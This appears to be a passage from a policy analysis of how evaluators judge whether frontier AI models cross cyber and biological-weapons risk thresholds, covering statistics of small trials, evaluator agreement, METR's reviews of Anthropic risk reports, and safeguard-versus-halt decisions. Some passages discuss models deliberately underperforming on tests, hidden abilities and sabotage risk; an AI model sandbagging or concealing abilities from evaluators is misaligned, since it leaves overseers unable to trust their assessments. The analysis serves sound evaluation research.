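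This is much clearer than asking whether a model gives "significant" help. It needs no base case, and evaluators who follow the instructions cannot reach different verdicts by allowing a model different amounts of computing power. That matters because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. However, Anterola and colleagues note that nobody had yet independently replicated the institute's results.

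They also try to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the verdict. Evaluators would calculate a confidence interval for the model's true success rate using the standard Clopper–Pearson method. The model would cross the threshold only if the interval's lower end was above zero. For two successes in ten, the interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

The condition does not do what they want. In a 95 per cent interval, the lower end is the true success rate at which a result at least this good would have only a 2.5 per cent chance. For one success in ten runs, that rate *p* satisfies

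1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* = 0.25 per cent. That is already above zero. The same is true for any result with at least one success, because a model whose true rate is zero never succeeds. The rule therefore means "one success is enough", and a single lucky run can still decide the verdict.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 10 per cent and two evaluators each run the test ten times. Each has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no success and a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one. They disagree if only one of them sees a success, which happens about 45 per cent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). With 30 runs each, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 4 per cent, and they disagree about 8 per cent of the time.

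More runs can also make disagreement more common. The table gives the chance that two evaluators disagree under the one-success rule.

| Model's true success rate | 10 runs each | 30 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 39% | 46% |
| 5% | 48% | 34% | 1% |
| 10% | 45% | 8% | under 1% |
| 30% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, two evaluators with ten runs each will usually both see no successes. With 100 runs each, they have only slightly better than an even chance of agreeing on whether the model can succeed at all. Extra runs make evaluators more likely to agree about stronger models, but they also create new disagreements about weaker models that would have failed every time in a smaller test.

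The number of runs therefore implicitly sets a cutoff for the model's success rate. A model has an even chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs if its true success rate is 6.7 per cent, but in 30 runs it needs a rate of only 2.3 per cent. Announcing the number beforehand prevents an evaluator from continuing until the model succeeds, or stopping before it does. But unless the threshold itself specifies the number, a lenient evaluator can still announce ten runs and a strict one 30.

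A cutoff above zero would solve this problem if evaluators could do enough runs. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5 per cent, for example, a model would need three successes in ten runs, or five in 30. As evaluators added runs, they would come to disagree only about models with true rates just above 5 per cent. Someone would have to defend the choice of 5 per cent, but the one-success rule also implies a rate, which nobody has stated or defended.

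Ten runs would still be too few under the stricter rule. In April, Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold with three successes, while GPT-5.5 would have fallen short with two. GPT-5.5's result is also uncertain, because the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* lists three completions for it. If the extra success came from a second set of runs, GPT-5.5 would have crossed the threshold in one set but not the other.

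The latest models had also saturated the institute's tests by May, according to The Decoder. Anterola and colleagues propose two higher thresholds, one for models that find unknown software flaws on their own and another for models that break into "hardened", or well-defended, targets from start to finish. They say AI systems already meet the first for open-source software, where one system, TitanCA, found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. To apply the second, evaluators would again need to agree on a definition, because they could differ on which networks count as hardened.

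### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement between evaluators can be misleading when most models are far from a threshold. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 200 models and agree on 170 of them, or 85 per cent, and each says "not crossed" for 90 per cent of the models. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree about 82 per cent of the time, because both would say "not crossed" for 81 per cent of the models (0.9 × 0.9) and "crossed" for 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

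Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value reflects serious disagreement about which models have crossed the threshold. Each evaluator identifies 20, but only five models are in both sets.

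Kappa depends on the mix of models. If both evaluators had said "crossed" for half of the 200, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 85 per cent raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A study should therefore describe its mix of models and report separately how often evaluators agree about crossings. If all the verdicts are the same, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 100 per cent.

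### How METR came to agree with Anthropic

In four reviews of Anthropic published in 2026, METR agreed each time with the company's conclusion that the risk in question was low or very low. METR's reasons for agreeing are more informative than the verdicts, which don't show whether the two would agree about a dangerous model.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic supported this argument with eight claims, including that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low,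 but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they placed much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This difference could lead METR and Anthropic to opposite verdicts as soon as models improve, even if neither changes its standards. If a new model is much more capable and the safeguards stay the same, METR loses its main reason for thinking the risk is low, while Anthropic keeps several of its own.

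Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. The internal report included examples that the public version left out, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could reasonably have trusted the monitoring more.

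The date of a review can matter as much as access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. A reviewer with the same standards could therefore have rejected Anthropic's conclusion in February and accepted it in May.

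In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers similarly agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. They gave weight to the weeks in which people had used the model without major incidents. This kind of evidence is useful for assessing a released model but isn't available when deciding whether to release one.

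METR also knew Anthropic's conclusions before it began, which may have influenced its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's, and that they follow a standard process that others can reproduce. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks much of this is premature. She writes that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For that risk, evaluators may need to agree on what to measure before anyone can usefully study whether their verdicts match.

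### Joint tests and expert graders

National AI safety institutes have tested models together, but joint testing does not necessarily measure agreement. In 2024, the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran separate, complementary tests, which let them examine more of the model's behavior but could not show whether both teams would have reached the same verdict from the same test. An international network of institutes has since run shared tests, partly to compare methods. To measure agreement, each institute would have to record its verdict before seeing anyone else's. If they publish only a joint conclusion, readers cannot tell how much they initially disagreed.

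Many tests for biological and chemical weapons add another source of disagreement, because experts have to grade written plans and can reasonably differ on whether a plan would work, whereas a simulated network attack either succeeds or fails. Murray and colleagues' two groups of experts disagreed with each other, which is a good reason to measure how much graders disagree, although those experts were forecasting cyberattacks, not grading weapons plans.

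Suppose graders score plans out of ten, a plan crosses the threshold at five, and a typical grader's score is off by one point in either direction. A plan that deserves exactly five will often cross the threshold with one grader but not with another. If four graders score it separately and their errors are independent, averaging their scores halves the typical error. Averaging does not remove the error if all four overvalue written detail and underestimate the difficulty of laboratory work. A developer that publishes only the average also hides whether the graders agreed.

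### When evaluators agree and are wrong

Detailed instructions for a test can increase agreement without making the verdict more accurate. Suppose a model completes a network attack in 0.5 per cent of runs on the test budget, but in 20 per cent of runs on the larger budget that a criminal group can afford. Under the one-success rule with ten runs, two evaluators would agree about 91 per cent of the time. In nearly all of those cases, both would conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, which would be correct for the test budget but would miss the danger from a group with the larger budget.

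A model that deliberately does badly on tests could mislead evaluators in the same way. If everyone uses the same test, the model has to recognise only that one. The agreement requirement in the UK government's 2023 guide is therefore only a minimum. Regulators could keep the standard test for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, and have some teams look for failures with different tools and larger budgets. Those teams would agree less often, but their disagreements could reveal what the standard test misses.

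Checking evaluators' accuracy requires cases in which the answer is known. Researchers could train models to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, which they show only when given a particular signal, and then see which evaluators find it. They could also compare early verdicts with what people later managed to do with the same models.

### A study that would settle the matter

A direct test would have several teams judge the same models without knowing each other's verdicts. For example, six teams could each assess 20 models against the same written thresholds, which would give 15 pairs of verdicts to compare for each model. Most of the models should be close to a threshold, because agreement about very weak or very strong ones shows little. Some should have hidden abilities known only to the organisers.

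The teams would work in two stages. In the first, all teams would receive the same test results and background evidence, so any disagreement would have to come from the wording of the thresholds or the way the teams combine evidence. Half of the teams could use the current wording and half a more precise version, to test how much the change reduces disagreement. Each team would give a verdict and a probability that the model had crossed the threshold. Teams with different verdicts may nearly agree about the evidence, as with estimates of 45 and 55 per cent, or disagree sharply, as with 5 and 95 per cent.

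In the second stage, the teams would run their own tests, so their verdicts could also differ because of elicitation or chance. The organisers could separate the two by giving each team some models twice under different names. If a team contradicts its own earlier verdict as often as it contradicts other teams, the main problem is chance, and more runs or a better cutoff should help. If each team is consistent but the teams disagree, they are probably testing in different ways.

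The organisers would also need to vary access to evidence. Some teams could see only what a company normally publishes, while others could see internal test records and training data. This would show how often confidential evidence changes a verdict, and companies would find it harder to justify redacting the kinds of evidence that regularly change it.

Such a study would be expensive. At 100 million tokens per run, 30 runs of the network attack could use three billion tokens per model, or 360 billion for six teams and 20 models. Keeping the teams blind would also be hard, because they might recognise a model from its style or abilities. The first stage avoids most of the computing cost, since all the teams share one set of results. Companies would still have to release those results, and they may do so only if new legal audit duties require it.

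## How much margin to leave when studies are small

Even evaluators who share all their results must decide how much doubt a small study leaves. A trial with a few dozen people can find an average effect well below a threshold when the true effect is well above it. The threshold that Raman and colleagues propose for CBRN weapons is a useful example because it is numerical and several teams have run trials that measure something similar.

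### The 25-point rule

Under this rule, a model presents an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, or a similar technical measure, by at least 25 points out of 100.
- It closes at least half the gap between untrained people and experts, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

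Which of these thresholds applies depends on how a study reports its results, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose untrained people score 20 out of 100 for plan accuracy, experts score 50, and a model raises the untrained score to 38. The 18-point gain falls short of the 25-point threshold, but the model has closed 60 per cent of the gap with experts, which is enough to cross the threshold for that measure. Evaluators therefore need to know which measure counts before the study starts.

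Raman and colleagues took their threshold, a 25-point rise in accuracy, from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had used that rise as a "yellow line", meant as an early warning. Raman and colleagues chose it because they thought Anthropic's "red line", at the level of human experts, was too tolerant.

That explains where 25 came from, but the authors give no evidence that the risk becomes intolerable at 25 points rather than at 15 or 40. They also took the number from a measure of a plan's accuracy and applied it to the probability that an attack succeeds, where it means something quite different. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and 1 per cent succeed, or about one successful attack a decade. If a model raised the success rate to 21 per cent, there would be about two a year on average, but the model would not cross the threshold because the rise is only 20 points.

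So the rule is most lenient where untrained people almost always fail, as they probably do with the worst weapons. A regulator could correct this by deriving a separate, much lower threshold for the probability of success. But whatever the threshold, someone has to decide how to compare an uncertain trial result with it.

### Two ways to read a trial

Raman and colleagues mention two decision rules and leave the choice to the developer. Under the average rule, a model is below the threshold if the average uplift in the trial is less than 25 points. Under the upper-bound rule, the upper end of the confidence interval must be less than 25 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95 trials out of 100.

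Take a trial with 40 people in each group. Without the model 30 per cent complete the task, and with it 45 per cent do. The uplift is 15 points, and the usual formula gives an interval of

15 ± 1.96 × √(30 × 70 / 40 + 45 × 55 / 40) = 15 ± 21

or about −6 to +36. By the average rule the model is comfortably below the threshold. By the upper-bound rule it isn't, because a true uplift of 36 points would be compatible with the data.

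A significance test gives a third, misleading result. The uplift is not statistically significant, because a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in six even if the model made no difference. But the test compares the uplift with zero, while the threshold is 25. A model with "no significant uplift" may have no effect or may be well over the threshold, and the smaller the trial, the more likely a dangerous model is to get this result.

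The two rules differ a great deal. If 12 of the 40 people without the model succeed, the average rule allows up to 21 successes among those with the model, while the upper-bound rule allows up to 13.

If a model's true uplift is 30 points, a trial of this size will produce an average below 25 about three times in ten, and the average rule would then miss the crossing. The upper-bound rule would miss a crossing in at most about one trial in 40, but it would also fail to clear a model that provides no uplift about a third of the time.

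More participants reduce these false alarms. If the trial again found a 15-point uplift, it would need about 176 people in each group to bring the upper bound below 25:

(1.96 / 10)² × (30 × 70 + 45 × 55) ≈ 176

The 10 is the distance in points between the result and the threshold. Even 176 is optimistic, because a model whose true uplift is 15 points will score above 15 in about half of all trials. The table gives the numbers for other models, assuming 30 per cent of people succeed without help.

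| True uplift | People per group if the trial finds exactly this uplift | People per group for an 80 per cent chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 26 | 53 |
| 10 points | 77 | 157 |
| 15 points | 176 | 360 |
| 20 points | 707 | 1,445 |

A developer can clear a harmless model with a fairly small trial, but a model close to the threshold may need a trial larger than anyone has run. The required size also depends on the choice of interval. A 90 per cent interval would require 124 people per group instead of 176. Raman and colleagues don't specify the level, but a usable threshold would need to include it.

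The upper-bound rule has precedents. Raman and colleagues cite a common standard for validating medical products that requires manufacturers to show 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. One way to meet it is to test 59 devices without a failure, because a product that fails one time in 20 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 tests. A manufacturer that tests only ten devices has not met the standard even if all ten work.

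The strongest reason to prefer the upper-bound rule for AI is that it encourages developers to run larger studies. If a model passes whenever a trial finds no significant uplift, the developer does best to run a tiny trial. Under the upper-bound rule, a small trial makes it harder for the model to pass, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one. Raman and colleagues also say that an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to further testing with a larger sample, so overlap alone doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

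But a developer could use this rule to clear any model by giving participants an impossible task. If nobody in either group succeeds, a standard method puts the upper bound below 25 points with only 12 people per group. The threshold should therefore require evidence that at least experts can complete the task in the time allowed.

### What the trials have found

The first trials were small and measured planning, not laboratory work. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. With GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

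The research institute RAND published a similar exercise that year, in which teams wrote attack plans with or without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives a sample of 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64. Chance alone would often produce a difference as large as the one RAND saw. The p-value doesn't show how large a real difference the study could have missed. The paper also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts in three groups, which also found no significant uplift.

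Early laboratory trials were smaller still. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. Another, from 2025, had five people in each group, and its results leaned towards the group with AI. With five per group, the upper bound would be about 43 points even if nobody in either group succeeded. These pilots could not have been used to clear any model under the upper-bound rule, though they may have taught researchers how to run a better trial.

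Anthropic's 2025 planning trial was also small, but it found a much larger effect. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave an average score of 25 per cent to plans written without a model, 42 per cent to those written with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent to those written with Claude Opus 4. Both models lacked their usual safeguards. The uplift was 17 percentage points for Sonnet 4 and 38 for Opus 4.

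Anthropic's own limits were ratios. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and treated an uplift of five times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 reached 2.53 times and Sonnet 4 reached 1.70. The control group scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125 per cent, which is impossible. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if that means 80 points. The 25-point rule was stricter here, since it corresponds to a score of 50 per cent, twice the control group's.

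Anthropic left a margin when it released Opus 4. The model's result was below the 2.8 limit, but the company decided it was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

This trial casts doubt on the 25-point rule itself, because every participant made at least one critical failure, including those who used Opus 4. The model raised the quality of plans by 38 points, which crosses the threshold, but it may not have raised anyone's chance of success at all, and there was no evidence that it raised that chance enough to cross the threshold.

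In two larger studies from 2026, this gap between planning and doing was wider. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

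Of the people with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The upper bound on the difference was far below the 25-point threshold. Among the separate tasks, the exception was growing cells, where people with the models did better by 13.6 points and the upper bound was 28.1 points. With the same difference, the trial would have needed about 137 people per group, nearly twice as many as it had, to bring the upper bound below the threshold. Among people who attended regularly, the gain was 17.2 points and statistically significant.

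Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This ratio can't be compared with a 25-point threshold without knowing the starting score. The gain would be about 16 points if novices without models got 5 per cent right, and about 32 points if they got 10 per cent right. The comparison with experts is clearer, because novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores, and so more than closed the gap. Those results would cross the threshold if the novices' gains were also at least 10 points.

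The table applies both decision rules to the trials that report results in points. Anthropic gives its scores with a margin, such as "63% ± 13%", but doesn't say what the margin measures. The intervals for its models are therefore estimates, based on the interpretation that makes them narrowest.

| Trial and outcome | People per group | Uplift in points | 95 per cent interval | Average below 25? | Upper bound below 25? |
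|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans with Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 | 38 | 26 to 50 at the narrowest | No | No |
| Anthropic, plans with Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 | 17 | 6 to 28 at the narrowest | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 76 and 77 | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 76 and 77 | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells, regular attenders | 64 and 64 | 17.2 | 1.5 to 31.8 | Yes | No |

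Taken literally, the Berkeley rule is met if a model crosses the threshold at just one stage of an attack. If planning counts as a stage, Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold in May 2025. The choice of decision rule matters most for Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold, and the average rule would give the same result, but the upper-bound rule would have required a larger trial.

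The good result for the three core tasks also needs care, because the interval is narrow in percentage points only because so few people finished them, a milder form of the impossible-task problem. The success rate with models could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also found that people with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the study tracked, so the models helped somewhat even where completion rates barely differed.

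A more recent trial has the opposite problem, a base case that is too high. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small planning exercise that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection says that the study is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even a large trial of this kind could miss a threshold crossing. If Kimi K3 raises novices' scores by 30 points compared with using the internet, and Beam raises them by 32, the trial would find an uplift of only two points.

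### Why a trial result needs further margin

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part and how they did, not for the possibility that the trial measured something milder than the real danger. If the participants use the model badly, adding a thousand more like them will narrow the interval, but the estimate will still be too low.

Both studies from 2026 provide good evidence of weak elicitation. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were failing to draw out available help. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. An attacker with months to practise might do better, but people who used the models more did not grow cells more successfully, which suggests that practice alone may not be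 enough.

The choice of participants also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no such pattern, but only one of their tasks had enough successes to look for it.

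Another reason to leave margin is that models improve after evaluators test them. Anthropic ran its trial of Sonnet 4 on an early version that it thought was probably less capable than the final one. After release, users can connect a model to specialised software, and developers can train it further. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because better tools for biologists have appeared since their trial.

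How much this matters depends on how the model is released. The margin for an online service has to last only until the next test, while the margin for open weights has to cover everything that anyone might add to the model for as long as people use it. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders can even build an open-weights model into autonomous tools. A trial of the original model with ordinary users would not measure the effects of any of these changes.

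Progress between tests can also use up a margin quickly. In Anthropic's previous round of testing, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times, which is a rise of about 13 points on a control score of 25 per cent. Opus 4, released three months later, produced a rise of 38 points. The difference of 25 points is as large as the whole threshold. A company that assumed Sonnet 3.7's successor would perform similarly would not have expected uplift to go from well below the threshold to well above it in one release.

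Large trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Each participant could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory. If everyone used all of that time, a trial with 360 people in each group would take over 110,000 participant hours. Developers will therefore often have to judge a new model from a large trial of an old one and a small trial of the new one, and the margin has to cover the difference between the two models.

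Some corrections lower the estimated risk instead of raising it. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could do the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to do all of it, in order and in secret. Raman and colleagues do not reduce their risk estimate to account for these obstacles, so their threshold already includes some margin.

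### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists have long had to set limits for people from small studies of animals. They usually start with the highest dose that causes no observed harm in the animals. They divide it by ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people becomes 0.5. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this hundredfold margin in the 1950s. Regulators may divide by further factors if a study was short, if even the lowest dose did some harm, or if whole types of study are missing.

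This system is useful because it gives each source of uncertainty its own factor, which a company can try to reduce through research. For example, if a company shows that people and rats process a chemical in the same way, regulators can lower the factor for differences between species. Raman and colleagues ask for "adequate margins of safety" but don't divide the margin in this way, so a developer can't tell how much stricter poor elicitation makes the threshold, or what it would gain by improving elicitation.

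An AI regulator could copy the method by multiplying the measured uplift by, say, 1.5 for weak elicitation and another 1.5 for later improvement, or 2.25 in all. A trial's upper bound would then have to stay below 25 / 2.25, or about 11 points. The main weakness of the comparison is that these two factors are invented. Toxicologists' factors of ten also began largely as a convention, but researchers have since checked them against data on many chemicals, and no comparable data exist for AI models.

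A tenth of a dose is a tenth of the exposure, but nobody knows whether half the uplift on a test means half the danger. A model may also change after it is tested, whereas a chemical stays the same. It is therefore safer for AI regulators to copy toxicology's practice of listing each source of uncertainty than to copy its safety factor of ten.

### When margins pile up

One objection is that with enough factors, every model becomes intolerable. Applying the combined factor of 2.25 to the laboratory trial would leave the three core tasks below the threshold, since 6.9 × 2.25 is about 16. But four of the five separate tasks would exceed it, including using a pipette accurately, where the trial found a gain of only 4.2 points. Without the factors, only growing cells would exceed the threshold.

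The result is worse in the earlier example with 40 people per group. Suppose 12 people succeed in each group, so the model makes no difference. The upper bound is still about 20 points, and multiplying it by 2.25 raises it to 45. A developer would need about 131 people per group to clear a model that helps nobody, which would defeat the purpose of a threshold.

Checking several stages makes a useless model more likely to fail, even without extra factors. With 40 people per group, such a model has about a one-in-three chance of failing the upper-bound rule on a single task. If evaluators check five such tasks and the results are independent, it has a nearly nine-in-ten chance of failing at least one.

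In toxicology, a 2002 review panel at the US Environmental Protection Agency advised against combined uncertainty factors above 3,000. The panel thought the agency should not derive an exposure limit from data so poor that a larger factor seemed necessary. An AI regulator could likewise agree on a maximum for the total allowance used to interpret a trial. If a trial needs more than that, evaluators should report that it was inconclusive rather than that the model has crossed the threshold.

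Some of the accumulated margin also comes from double counting. Raman and colleagues set their threshold at 25 points, well short of expert level, partly because evaluators may fail to draw out a model's full ability. A regulator that adopts this threshold and then multiplies the result by a factor for weak elicitation counts the same doubt twice. It could instead set the threshold at the best estimate of where severe harm begins and apply every allowance openly, or keep the conservative threshold and add allowances only for doubts it doesn't already cover.

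Multiplying factors also means assuming that everything goes wrong at once. If there is a one-in-ten chance that weak elicitation hid a large part of a model's ability, and an independent one-in-ten chance that later tools will add as much again, the chance of both is one in a hundred. A regulator could instead estimate a range for each uncertainty and combine the ranges by random sampling, as Murray and colleagues do for cyber risk. This would usually give a smaller margin than multiplying the worst cases. The two uncertainties may be linked, though, because a model whose abilities testers failed to draw out may also gain the most from better tools.

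A developer can often replace a factor with a measurement. It can train participants for a month instead of four hours, or have experts use the model on the same tasks, and see how much the uplift grows. If a month's training adds 3 points, the regulator has no reason to multiply the uplift by 1.5.

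## What to do when a crossing can be neither shown nor ruled out

A company with a finished model often has to decide how to protect it before better measurements are available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections against misuse and theft than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them.

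Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the lower weapons threshold to need only the older protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, but it didn't know whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, which requires ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the model, gives two reasons for applying the ASL-3 protections anyway. The company wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

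Anthropic called the step a precaution, but its policy left it little choice. The policy at the time required stricter protections for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The main new protection was a set of filters that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" and expected the filters to stop some legitimate questions. Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and measured 23.7 per cent more computing and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refused requests. The company also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model.

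Anthropic still released Opus 4 to the public, and the filters at first covered only biological weapons. They were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact, and vetted customers could get exemptions. The company also kept the option of removing the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online post, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The main difference is the option to remove the protections, which matters only if someone eventually determines whether the model has reached the threshold. Eleven months later, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed the lower weapons threshold.

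OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025. It defines its High threshold as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the GPT-5 system card, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the reasoning version as High anyway. It therefore used automated monitoring on conversations about biology, with some risk of refusing legitimate researchers. It still released GPT-5 to everyone, including free ChatGPT users.

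### The break-even probability

Both companies chose measures that were cheap compared with withholding a model. Whether such a measure is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and that the crossing will lead to harm unless someone acts. Let *C* be the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average if

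*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, the break-even probability is 1 per cent.

The probability *p* is the chance of a crossing multiplied by the chance that a crossing leads to harm. If evaluators put the first at 20 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, *p* is 1 per cent, which is the break-even probability. They can therefore have good reason to add safeguards even if they think a model is probably below the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, *L* falls to $5 billion and the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent.

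The size of the loss matters as much as its probability, and may be just as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Safeguards that cost $100 million break even at a probability of 10 per cent if the loss is $1 billion, but at only one in 100,000 if the loss is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

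Under deep uncertainty, evaluators may agree only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent. With a loss of $10 billion, the expected cost of doing nothing is between $10 million and $500 million. Safeguards priced at $100 million would cost more than the expected loss at the low end of the range but much less at the high end. The evaluators have no evidence that the midpoint is the right number. A range is enough to decide only if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point.

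Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. The worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage's least-regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

The table applies these rules to three measures, assuming that each would prevent the whole $10 billion loss and that a halt costs $500 million a week in lost revenue and lost benefits to users.

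| | Safeguards ($100 million) | Four-week halt ($2 billion) | Twelve-week halt ($6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| Expected value if *p* is 0.1% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Expected value if *p* is 5% | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Worst case | Act | Act | Act |
| Least regret | Act | Act | Don't act |

A company that skips the four-week halt and then suffers the disaster is $8 billion worse off than if it had halted. If it halts and there was no danger, it has wasted $2 billion. The least-regret rule therefore favours this halt. For a twelve-week halt, the regret is $4 billion if the company skips it and the disaster happens, and $6 billion if it halts and there was no danger, so the rule favours not halting.

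In a choice like this one, both rules build in an assumption about how likely the harm is. The worst-case rule gives the same answer as assuming that the harm is certain, and the least-regret rule gives the same answer as assuming that it is 50 per cent likely. Someone who thinks the probability is at most 5 per cent has little reason to accept either assumption. A middle course is to calculate the expected loss using the highest probability that evaluators consider plausible. In this example, that favours safeguards over either halt.

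### Why a halt needs more evidence than a filter

The choice of rule can decide whether a company halts, but it hardly matters for safeguards that impose little burden, because only someone confident that *p* is near the bottom of its range would refuse them. The burden of a halt also grows every week, and a company that plans to stop for four weeks may end up stopping for twelve if it hasn't said what would let it resume.

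Rivals make a halt by one company harder to justify. Suppose other developers are about to release equally capable models, and 90 per cent of the loss would occur whatever this company does. The four-week halt would then prevent $1 billion of harm and cost $2 billion, so it would not be justified even if a crossing were certain. Even the worst-case rule would favour carrying on, because the worst case would cost $11 billion with a halt ($2 billion plus the remaining $9 billion of harm) and $10 billion without one.

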